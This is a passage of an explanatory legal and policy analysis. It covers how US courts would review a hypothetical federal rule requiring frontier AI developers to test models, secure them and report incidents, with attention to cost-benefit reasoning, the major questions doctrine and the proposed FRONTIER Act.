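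The rule could also create new dangers. Gan distinguishes the risk of training a more capable model from the risk of having a dangerous model in use, which builds up month by month. Slowing development gives researchers more time to learn how to make models safe, but it also prolongs exposure to the second risk. Testers who look for ways to make a weapon may find some, and spies might try to steal a government file of incident reports. Delaying releases also keeps better tools from the people who defend computer networks. A rule that removed 20 percent of the risk but added back 5 percent would end up with the same $1.95 billion as in the example of companies moving abroad.

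A disaster would impose many of these costs too. Trout discusses a possible AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident that damaged the reputation of the whole nuclear industry. If a serious accident led governments to shut down AI research for years, patients would lose far more than a month of progress. The agency could count some of that avoided loss as a benefit of the rule.

### Whether this kind of analysis fits frontier AI

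Some researchers doubt that anyone can do this calculation properly. Carpenter and colleagues point out that in most fields, analysts know what can go wrong. If a new drug might damage the liver, doctors know what liver damage looks like, how to detect it and what it costs, but they don't know how often the drug will cause it. With frontier AI, nobody can list all the possible disasters, and a probability has little meaning if the analyst can't describe the event.

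*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes more practical difficulties. Established methods start from a product's intended use, but people use a general-purpose model for almost anything, including purposes its developer never considered. Most existing AI standards were written for narrow systems. Because the technology keeps changing, scientists have not reached a stable consensus on the risks, and evidence goes out of date quickly. In a 2024 RAND study, access to a language model made little difference to teams planning a hypothetical biological attack, but that result provides very little evidence about the models of late 2026.

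The figure of $13 million a life also leaves out losses that many people fear as much as death. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a roughly 25 percent chance that, if AI progress was rapid, two more of the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. No agency has a dollar value for living in a democracy, and permanent loss of human control over AI would be hard to price even if it killed nobody.

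These objections count heavily against publishing a single estimate of the rule's net benefit, but they do less damage to a break-even analysis. Shulman and Thornley are right that an estimate often doesn't need to be accurate, as long as the risk clearly exceeds some low value. For the catastrophe that kills a tenth of the population, a rule that removed 20 percent of the danger would still pass even if the experts' forecast were 50 times too high. For the million-death event, a modest change in the probability, the quality of the tests or the length of the delay reverses the answer, so the agency would do better to publish the whole range and say which values it relies on. It could also commit to redoing the analysis every year or two, using the incident reports and test results that the rule would produce.

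## How a court would review the AI rule

If a large developer sued over the $2 billion rule, it would first argue that no statute lets the agency make AI companies test their models, secure them and report incidents. A judge would decide that question without deferring to the agency, and in late 2026 the developer would probably win. The court would then have no need to consider the estimates of risk.

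### Whether any agency has the power

No federal statute in force gives an agency general authority over frontier AI. An executive order set up federal reviews of new frontier models, but companies take part voluntarily, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

An agency acting now would have to stretch an older law. The Defense Production Act lets the government collect information about industries important to national defense, and the Biden administration used it to make developers report on their largest models. The Act might support a requirement to report incidents, but it is a poor basis for requiring tests before a release. Export controls cover sending a model abroad, not releasing it at home. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair practices, but its statute requires an injury to consumers that has happened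 or is "likely." The Commission could argue that a smaller probability is enough when the injury would be enormous, but a 1-in-1,000 chance is hard to call likely.

The developer would also invoke the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected an EPA plan to move electricity generation away from coal. It held that an agency claiming a power of vast economic and political significance must point to "clear congressional authorization." Chief Justice Roberts applied the doctrine again in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), where the Court held that a 1977 emergency law did not let the President impose tariffs. Six justices agreed on the result, but only Gorsuch and Barrett joined Roberts on the doctrine. Justice Kagan and two others thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

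The law professor Ronald Levin concludes in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that the major questions doctrine now looks weaker. Barrett treats it as ordinary interpretation, and nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests he would have decided differently without it. But Levin's conclusion may not hold for a domestic rule. The three dissenters stressed the President's authority in foreign affairs when they voted to uphold the tariffs, and all three had joined the majority in *West Virginia*.

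The agency's best reply is that its rule is small, costing $2 billion a year, whereas the government collected more than $200 billion from the tariffs. The developer would add the cost of delayed models to the agency's figure. It would also quote the agency's own impact analysis, because an agency that expects to help avert a $13 trillion loss can't easily deny that the question is major. Roberts also thought it significant that no President had used the emergency law for tariffs in half a century, and he refused to make an exception for emergencies. A court would therefore probably strike down the testing and security requirements. Incident reporting has a better chance of surviving because it is closer to what some existing laws allow.

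### What the bills in Congress would change

The most relevant bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in July. It was still pending in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for large developers' plans to manage catastrophic risk. Those plans would have to cover dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and incidents, which is most of what the hypothetical rule covers. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

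If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the major questions argument would lose most of its force, because Congress would have addressed frontier models by name. The developer would then argue about the limits of the power the Act would grant, which its sponsors call "narrow" (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

One such limit concerns emergency orders. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk," and would bar federal officials from restricting a model on that ground in any other way. The developer could argue that a rule against releasing untested models is in effect an emergency order. The agency would answer that the rule addresses risks that are not yet imminent. That answer should succeed for a duty to test, but it is less convincing if a failed test automatically blocks the release.

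Under a recent Supreme Court ruling, a developer would also have to wait for a final order before raising the major questions doctrine against an emergency order. The FRONTIER Act would let a provisional emergency order last 45 days, and until a final order replaced it, courts could hear only constitutional claims. A similar restriction applied in *Mullin v. Friends of the Ruidosa Church* (November 9, 2026), where the Court let the government resume building border barriers in Texas. The Court thought a major questions claim was really a claim that an official had exceeded a statute, not a constitutional claim.

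### How three possible wordings would change the case

Suppose Congress does give an agency the power to regulate. What the agency must then prove depends on the words Congress chooses.

| Words in the statute | What the agency must show | What it may not need to show |
|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate" | It weighed the danger against every important cost | A dollar value for the danger |
| "Significant risk" | The danger is large enough to act on | An exact probability |
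| "Could pose a threat" | How a model could cause a catastrophe | How likely that is |

As in *Michigan*, the word "appropriate" requires the agency to consider cost, which includes any disadvantage. If the agency counts only the $2 billion, the rule breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of a million deaths by 1 in 6,500. Including a month's delay to every model raised the total to $13.3 billion in the earlier example, so the rule would have to cut that chance by about 1 in 980. The judge would expect the agency to have considered the delay, but would not choose between these figures.

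To argue over whether the risk is "significant," both sides would cite the benzene case, where Justice Stevens suggested that a reasonable person might act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. If AI progress is slow, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey puts the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity at 1 percent by 2050. That gives each American about a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in it. If progress is rapid, the chance is about 1 in 200. The developer would prefer to use the million-death event at 0.1 percent a year, which gives each American a yearly risk of only 1 in 340,000. The agency should answer that even this risk means 1,000 expected deaths a year, far more than benzene caused. It is uncertain whether the judge would accept the forecasts as reputable scientific opinion, but if so, the agency should win. This finding would not depend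 on how well the rule works, though that would matter later if the agency also had to justify the cost.

The law behind the MetLife designation uses the phrase "could pose a threat," which is the easiest wording to satisfy for an agency that can't estimate probabilities. An AI agency could assume that something goes wrong, as FSOC did, but it would have to trace each step that follows, for example from a model's advice on growing a virus to an outbreak and its death toll. Since almost anything "could" happen, a judge might exclude remote and speculative dangers, as courts did in the nuclear cases.

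The FRONTIER Act would require developers to look for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk." It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer could argue that "material" requires evidence of how likely the harm is. The phrase "necessary or appropriate" appears in the instruction to update the rules each year but not in the order to issue the first ones, so *Michigan* would be more useful against a later, stricter version than against the original rule.

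The bill also sets a test for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Outside assessors would ask whether their safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. This differs from asking whether a safeguard is worth its cost. Suppose a model is worth $50 billion a year to Americans and has a 0.1 percent yearly chance of killing a million of them, an expected loss of $13 billion. It passes without any safeguards, even if $1 billion of testing would cut the expected loss by $2.6 billion. If the chance is 1 percent, the expected loss is $130 billion, and the model fails unless its safeguards remove more than 60 percent of that loss.

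A very large developer could therefore argue that Congress wanted only enough safety to keep a model's benefits above its risks. The agency could reply that the bill uses this test for outside assessments, not for the minimum requirements that every large developer's plan must meet. The text supports the agency, but a judge might wonder why Congress would want the minimum to be stricter than the assessment.

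### Challenges to the analysis

If the statute says "appropriate," the developer would next challenge the agency's reasoning, probably starting with its estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe that killed a million people, and the developer would argue that the agency took its figure from a survey and that many of the same kinds of experts badly misjudged how fast AI would improve. The agency could reply that *State Farm* lets it act without direct evidence, and that courts defer most to predictions at the frontiers of science. Its case would be stronger if it also used the underwriters' scenarios and the developers' own risk reports, and explained why the sources differ. A judge would probably accept a reasoned range based on those sources.

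The judge would be much less tolerant of inconsistency. If the agency assumes rapid AI progress when it estimates the danger, it has to assume rapid progress when it estimates the cost of delay. If AI's annual benefit grew twice as fast as in the earlier example, a month's delay would cost $20 billion instead of $10 billion. The SEC lost the shareholder case partly because of this kind of inconsistency.

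The developer would then challenge the size of the loss. Suppose the agency includes a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance that AI kills everyone in the country. If those deaths are valued at $4,420 trillion, this adds $44 billion a year to the expected loss, and removing a tenth of it would be worth more than twice the rule's $2 billion cost. The developer would object that a loss this large could justify almost any restriction, and that the evidence for it is the weakest in the record. The agency would answer that leaving extinction out amounts to assigning it a probability of zero.

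Both objections are sound, so the agency should show its results with and without extinction. If the million-death scenario alone justifies the rule, the judge doesn't have to settle the dispute. If the rule is justified only when extinction is counted, the developer will cite the asbestos case, where Judge Smith let unquantified benefits decide only close cases. The agency could answer that it has estimated this benefit, but the judge may think a guess of 1 in 100,000 deserves no more weight than an unquantified benefit. Capping the loss would help only if the agency had a reason for choosing that cap.

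The developer's best argument concerns whether the rule would work. The agency multiplied three guesses to estimate that the rule would remove 20 percent of the danger. The developer could cite METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods, much as Judge Ginsburg used the Oak Ridge study against the valve rule.

The agency could reply that the rule is partly meant to find out what is happening. The D.C. Circuit accepted that reply from the CFTC, which could not have market data before it required companies to report. That argument should save the incident reporting requirement. Testing, however, is a precaution, and the agency could check whether it works before making companies pay for it. If engineers had planted dangerous flaws in several models and testers had found half of the flaws, the judge would have evidence to defer to. Without such evidence, the agency would probably lose the testing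 requirement.

A challenge over cost is the easiest to prepare for. If the agency neglected cost, a court would probably strike down the rule, as happened with four of PHMSA's pipeline standards. Companies know how long tests take and how much they earn from a new model, so the agency could hardly claim that the cost of delay is impossible to estimate. A wide range would probably be enough, as long as the agency then weighed it against the danger.

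Finally, the agency has to answer important objections before it issues the rule. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution plan by five votes to four. EPA had designed the plan for 23 states, but courts then put it on hold in several of them. The majority thought EPA had not adequately explained whether its limits still made sense for the remaining states. During the comment period, an AI developer could similarly ask what happens to the benefits if companies responsible for a quarter of the danger move abroad. In the earlier example, the benefit fell to just under $2 billion, so the agency could not dismiss the question as trivial.

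Secret evidence would make this harder. Courts generally expect an agency to disclose the main studies behind a rule so that the public can criticize them. But developers want to keep some of the best evidence secret, and the FRONTIER Act would exempt outside assessors' reports from public records requests. If the agency took its estimate of how well tests work from such a report, the developer's competitors could not check it. As in the Diablo Canyon case, secrecy might justify withholding parts of the analysis, but the agency would be safest if it published a detailed summary and made sure public evidence could support the rule on its own.

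### Three versions of the record

The same rule could survive or fail depending on how the agency justified it in the record.

| Main justification | Biggest weakness | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| One expected-value figure | One wrong input can reverse the answer | Probably struck down if the judge finds a serious error |
| A break-even range with scenarios | The required reduction may look too easy to claim | Probably upheld if evidence shows the tests work |
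| A purely qualitative case | It may look like a refusal to estimate | Depends heavily on the statute |

In the first version, the agency says that the million-death event has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year and that the rule reduces that risk by 20 percent. The benefit is $2.6 billion and the cost is $2 billion. This calculation is easy to follow, and a statute like the pipeline law, which requires a determination that benefits justify costs, might seem to call for it. But if the judge finds that the evidence supports only a 15 percent reduction, the benefit falls to $1.95 billion, which is less than the cost, and the agency loses its stated reason for the rule. Under *Chenery*, its lawyers couldn't then argue that the rule was worth having anyway. The calculation also makes the $600 million advantage look much more certain than it is.

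In the second version, the agency publishes the break-even reduction of 1 in 6,500, along with figures that account for different lengths of delay. It describes several ways a catastrophe could happen, shows where testing or security would interrupt each one, and explains why it thinks a reduction that large is plausible. An error in one scenario is less likely to lead a court to strike down the whole rule. The agency still needs evidence that the precautions work, because it could easily claim a reduction of 1 in 6,500 without any.

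The rule fails the cost-benefit test if the yearly chance of the million-death event is 0.01 percent, but could easily pass if the chance is 1 percent. The agency also has to decide which result to act on, rather than report both and leave the judge to choose. It might say that it finds a chance of at least 0.1 percent credible, or that it gives extra weight to the worse case because the loss would be irreversible. OMB's 2003 guidance allows extra caution if the agency explains it.

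With a purely qualitative record, the agency avoids arguing over whether to use 0.01 or 0.1 percent. It describes the danger, explains how its precautions would help, and concludes that they are worth the cost. The CFTC won with a record of this kind. This approach best fits a statute worded "could pose a threat" and would be risky under one like the pipeline law. Even under a statute worded "appropriate," the agency would need cost figures. The developer would point to the surveys and ask why the agency had ignored available numbers, much as Judge Smith asked why EPA had stopped counting lives after 13 years.

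The agency could combine the last two versions by offering the break-even range and a qualitative case as independent reasons for the rule. The qualitative case can't serve as a backup if it conflicts with the range. If the agency writes that the danger clearly justifies the cost, then shows a few pages later that the rule fails in half its scenarios, it must explain why it prefers the other half.

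### Challenging a repeal or a refusal to regulate

Now suppose the rule is in force and a new administration repeals it. The agency says companies will save $2 billion a year, and it assigns no value to the lost protection because nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. A state or a safety group sues.

The challengers would have a good case. Under *State Farm* and *Fox Television*, the agency has to explain why it no longer accepts its earlier findings. If it put the benefit at $2.6 billion in the old record, it can't put it at zero in the new one without explanation. The Ninth Circuit rejected similar treatment of carbon emissions. The agency's best reply is that it only declined to speculate about the risk and did not call it zero. A judge would probably answer that the agency had counted the savings in full and subtracted nothing for the danger.

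The agency could repeal the rule without denying the danger, however. If it found, and explained why, that testing removes 15 percent of the danger instead of 20, the rule's benefit would fall below its cost. METR's doubts about current testing methods would support such a finding. A repeal based on weak tests would be much harder to overturn than one that denied the danger, although the agency would also have to consider improving the tests, just as NHTSA should have considered airbags. The agency might also argue that it never had the power to issue the rule, and if the judge agreed, the size of the risk would not matter.

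A refusal to start a rule is harder to challenge. Anyone can petition an agency for a rule, and Livermore gives the example of *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). EPA had turned down a petition to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, partly because of uncertainty about climate change. The Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act covered those gases and that EPA had to give reasons connected to the statute. EPA could decline because of scientific uncertainty only if the uncertainty was too great to make a reasoned judgment. But the Court also called such review "extremely limited," and an agency that says it has more urgent work will usually win.

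Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary "shall" issue the first rules within 180 days. If the agency missed that deadline, a court could order it to issue the rules but couldn't dictate their content. If the statute used "may" instead, the challengers would have only the petition. A court can't order a rule that no statute authorizes, so neither a deadline suit nor the petition would be much use before Congress acts.

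The challengers would also need standing. Unlike people who live near a reactor, someone worried about AI faces the same danger as everyone else, so a judge may call the fear speculative, as the Ninth Circuit did in the collider case. A state might do better, because the Supreme Court let Massachusetts sue over its eroding coastline and gave weight to its position as a state.

### Would courts be much of an obstacle?

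A study posted on an online forum in 2024 concluded that judicial review of cost-benefit analysis was unlikely to stop a frontier AI rule. Its author estimated that about 30 percent of regulations challenged in court fail, but two administrative lawyers said judges seldom examine the substance of a cost-benefit analysis. The author thought an agency could make even a controversial choice if it gave reasons, and guessed that four paragraphs about unquantified benefits would not support a $600 million rule but several pages probably would.

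The author wrote the study before the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and said that the future would be unclear if that happened. Overruling *Chevron* has made the agency's authority much harder to establish, because a judge no longer has to accept the agency's reasonable reading of an old statute that might cover AI. *Ohio v. EPA* showed that one poorly answered comment can stop a major rule, and the 2024 pipeline decision showed how closely judges may check costs. Companies also have longer to sue, because under *Corner Post* (2024) the usual six-year limit starts when a rule first harms the company. A developer founded in 2032 could therefore challenge a rule from 2027. The judge would normally still review that rule on the 2027 record, which by then would be badly out of date about AI.

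Other changes favor the agency. *Seven County* and the 2026 reactor ruling both suggest that judges remain willing to defer to agencies on technical predictions, although neither concerned costly rules on industry.

The study still seems right that courts would rarely strike down a rule over a reasonable disagreement about a probability. But its prediction covered only cost-benefit analysis, and the AI rule is now weakest on the agency's authority to issue it. The study also assumed that an agency would explain its controversial choices at length. The omissions that lose cases, such as failing to examine a cost or answer a comment, are mostly failures to give that explanation. The White House may be a bigger obstacle than the courts, because Executive Order 14192 limits the cost of most new rules that Congress has not ordered.

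### What happens if the agency loses

A court that finds a rule unlawful usually vacates it, or strikes it down. If the agency lacked authority to issue the rule, it normally cannot try again until Congress acts. If only the reasoning was faulty, the agency can try again with a better record, but a new rule may take years, and by then the models the original rule was written for will be obsolete.

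The court can also send the rule back without striking it down. Under *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), the D.C. Circuit considers how serious the flaw is, including whether the agency could probably fix it, and how much disruption striking the rule down would cause. After *Michigan*, the court sent the mercury limits back but left them in force. An AI agency that forgot to estimate the cost of a week's delay would have a good argument for the same treatment, since it could supply the estimate fairly quickly. Its argument would be much weaker if it had no evidence that its tests worked.

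The agency would say that striking the rule down would expose the public to a catastrophe in the meantime. The developer would answer that the agency failed to establish the size of that danger. A judge might find ordinary disruption easier to assess than that danger. If companies had already built secure computer systems, leaving the security requirement in place would cost them little, but each month of mandatory testing could delay another model.

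A court can also strike down only part of a rule, as the D.C. Circuit did when it removed gathering lines from the valve rule. The agency should therefore explain why the testing, security and incident reporting requirements are each worth their cost, and whether each would work without the others. A court could then uphold the reporting requirement even if it found the evidence for testing too weak.

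State laws complicate the remedy. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, whether or not the federal rules are in force. If a court struck down the federal minimum requirements, California and New York could not replace them with new duties of their own in these areas. Developers would still have to publish and follow a safety plan, because the bill itself requires one, but no regulator would have set a minimum for what the plan must achieve.

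Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur* reports that in October 2026 the Trump administration asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges can strike down a rule for everyone. If the Court says they can't, a judgment against the AI rule might protect only the developers that sued. With so few frontier companies, one winner could release its models a month before its competitors, which would give every other developer a strong reason to sue.

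A developer can ask the court to suspend the rule while the lawsuit continues. It must usually show that it is likely to win and would suffer serious harm in the meantime. If the suspension lasts 18 months, several generations of models could reach the public without the required tests, even if the developer eventually loses. The FRONTIER Act would address this problem only for emergency orders, not ordinary rules. A final order would stay in effect unless the court suspended it, and the court would have to set a schedule within ten days. The order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding based on the facts at that time.
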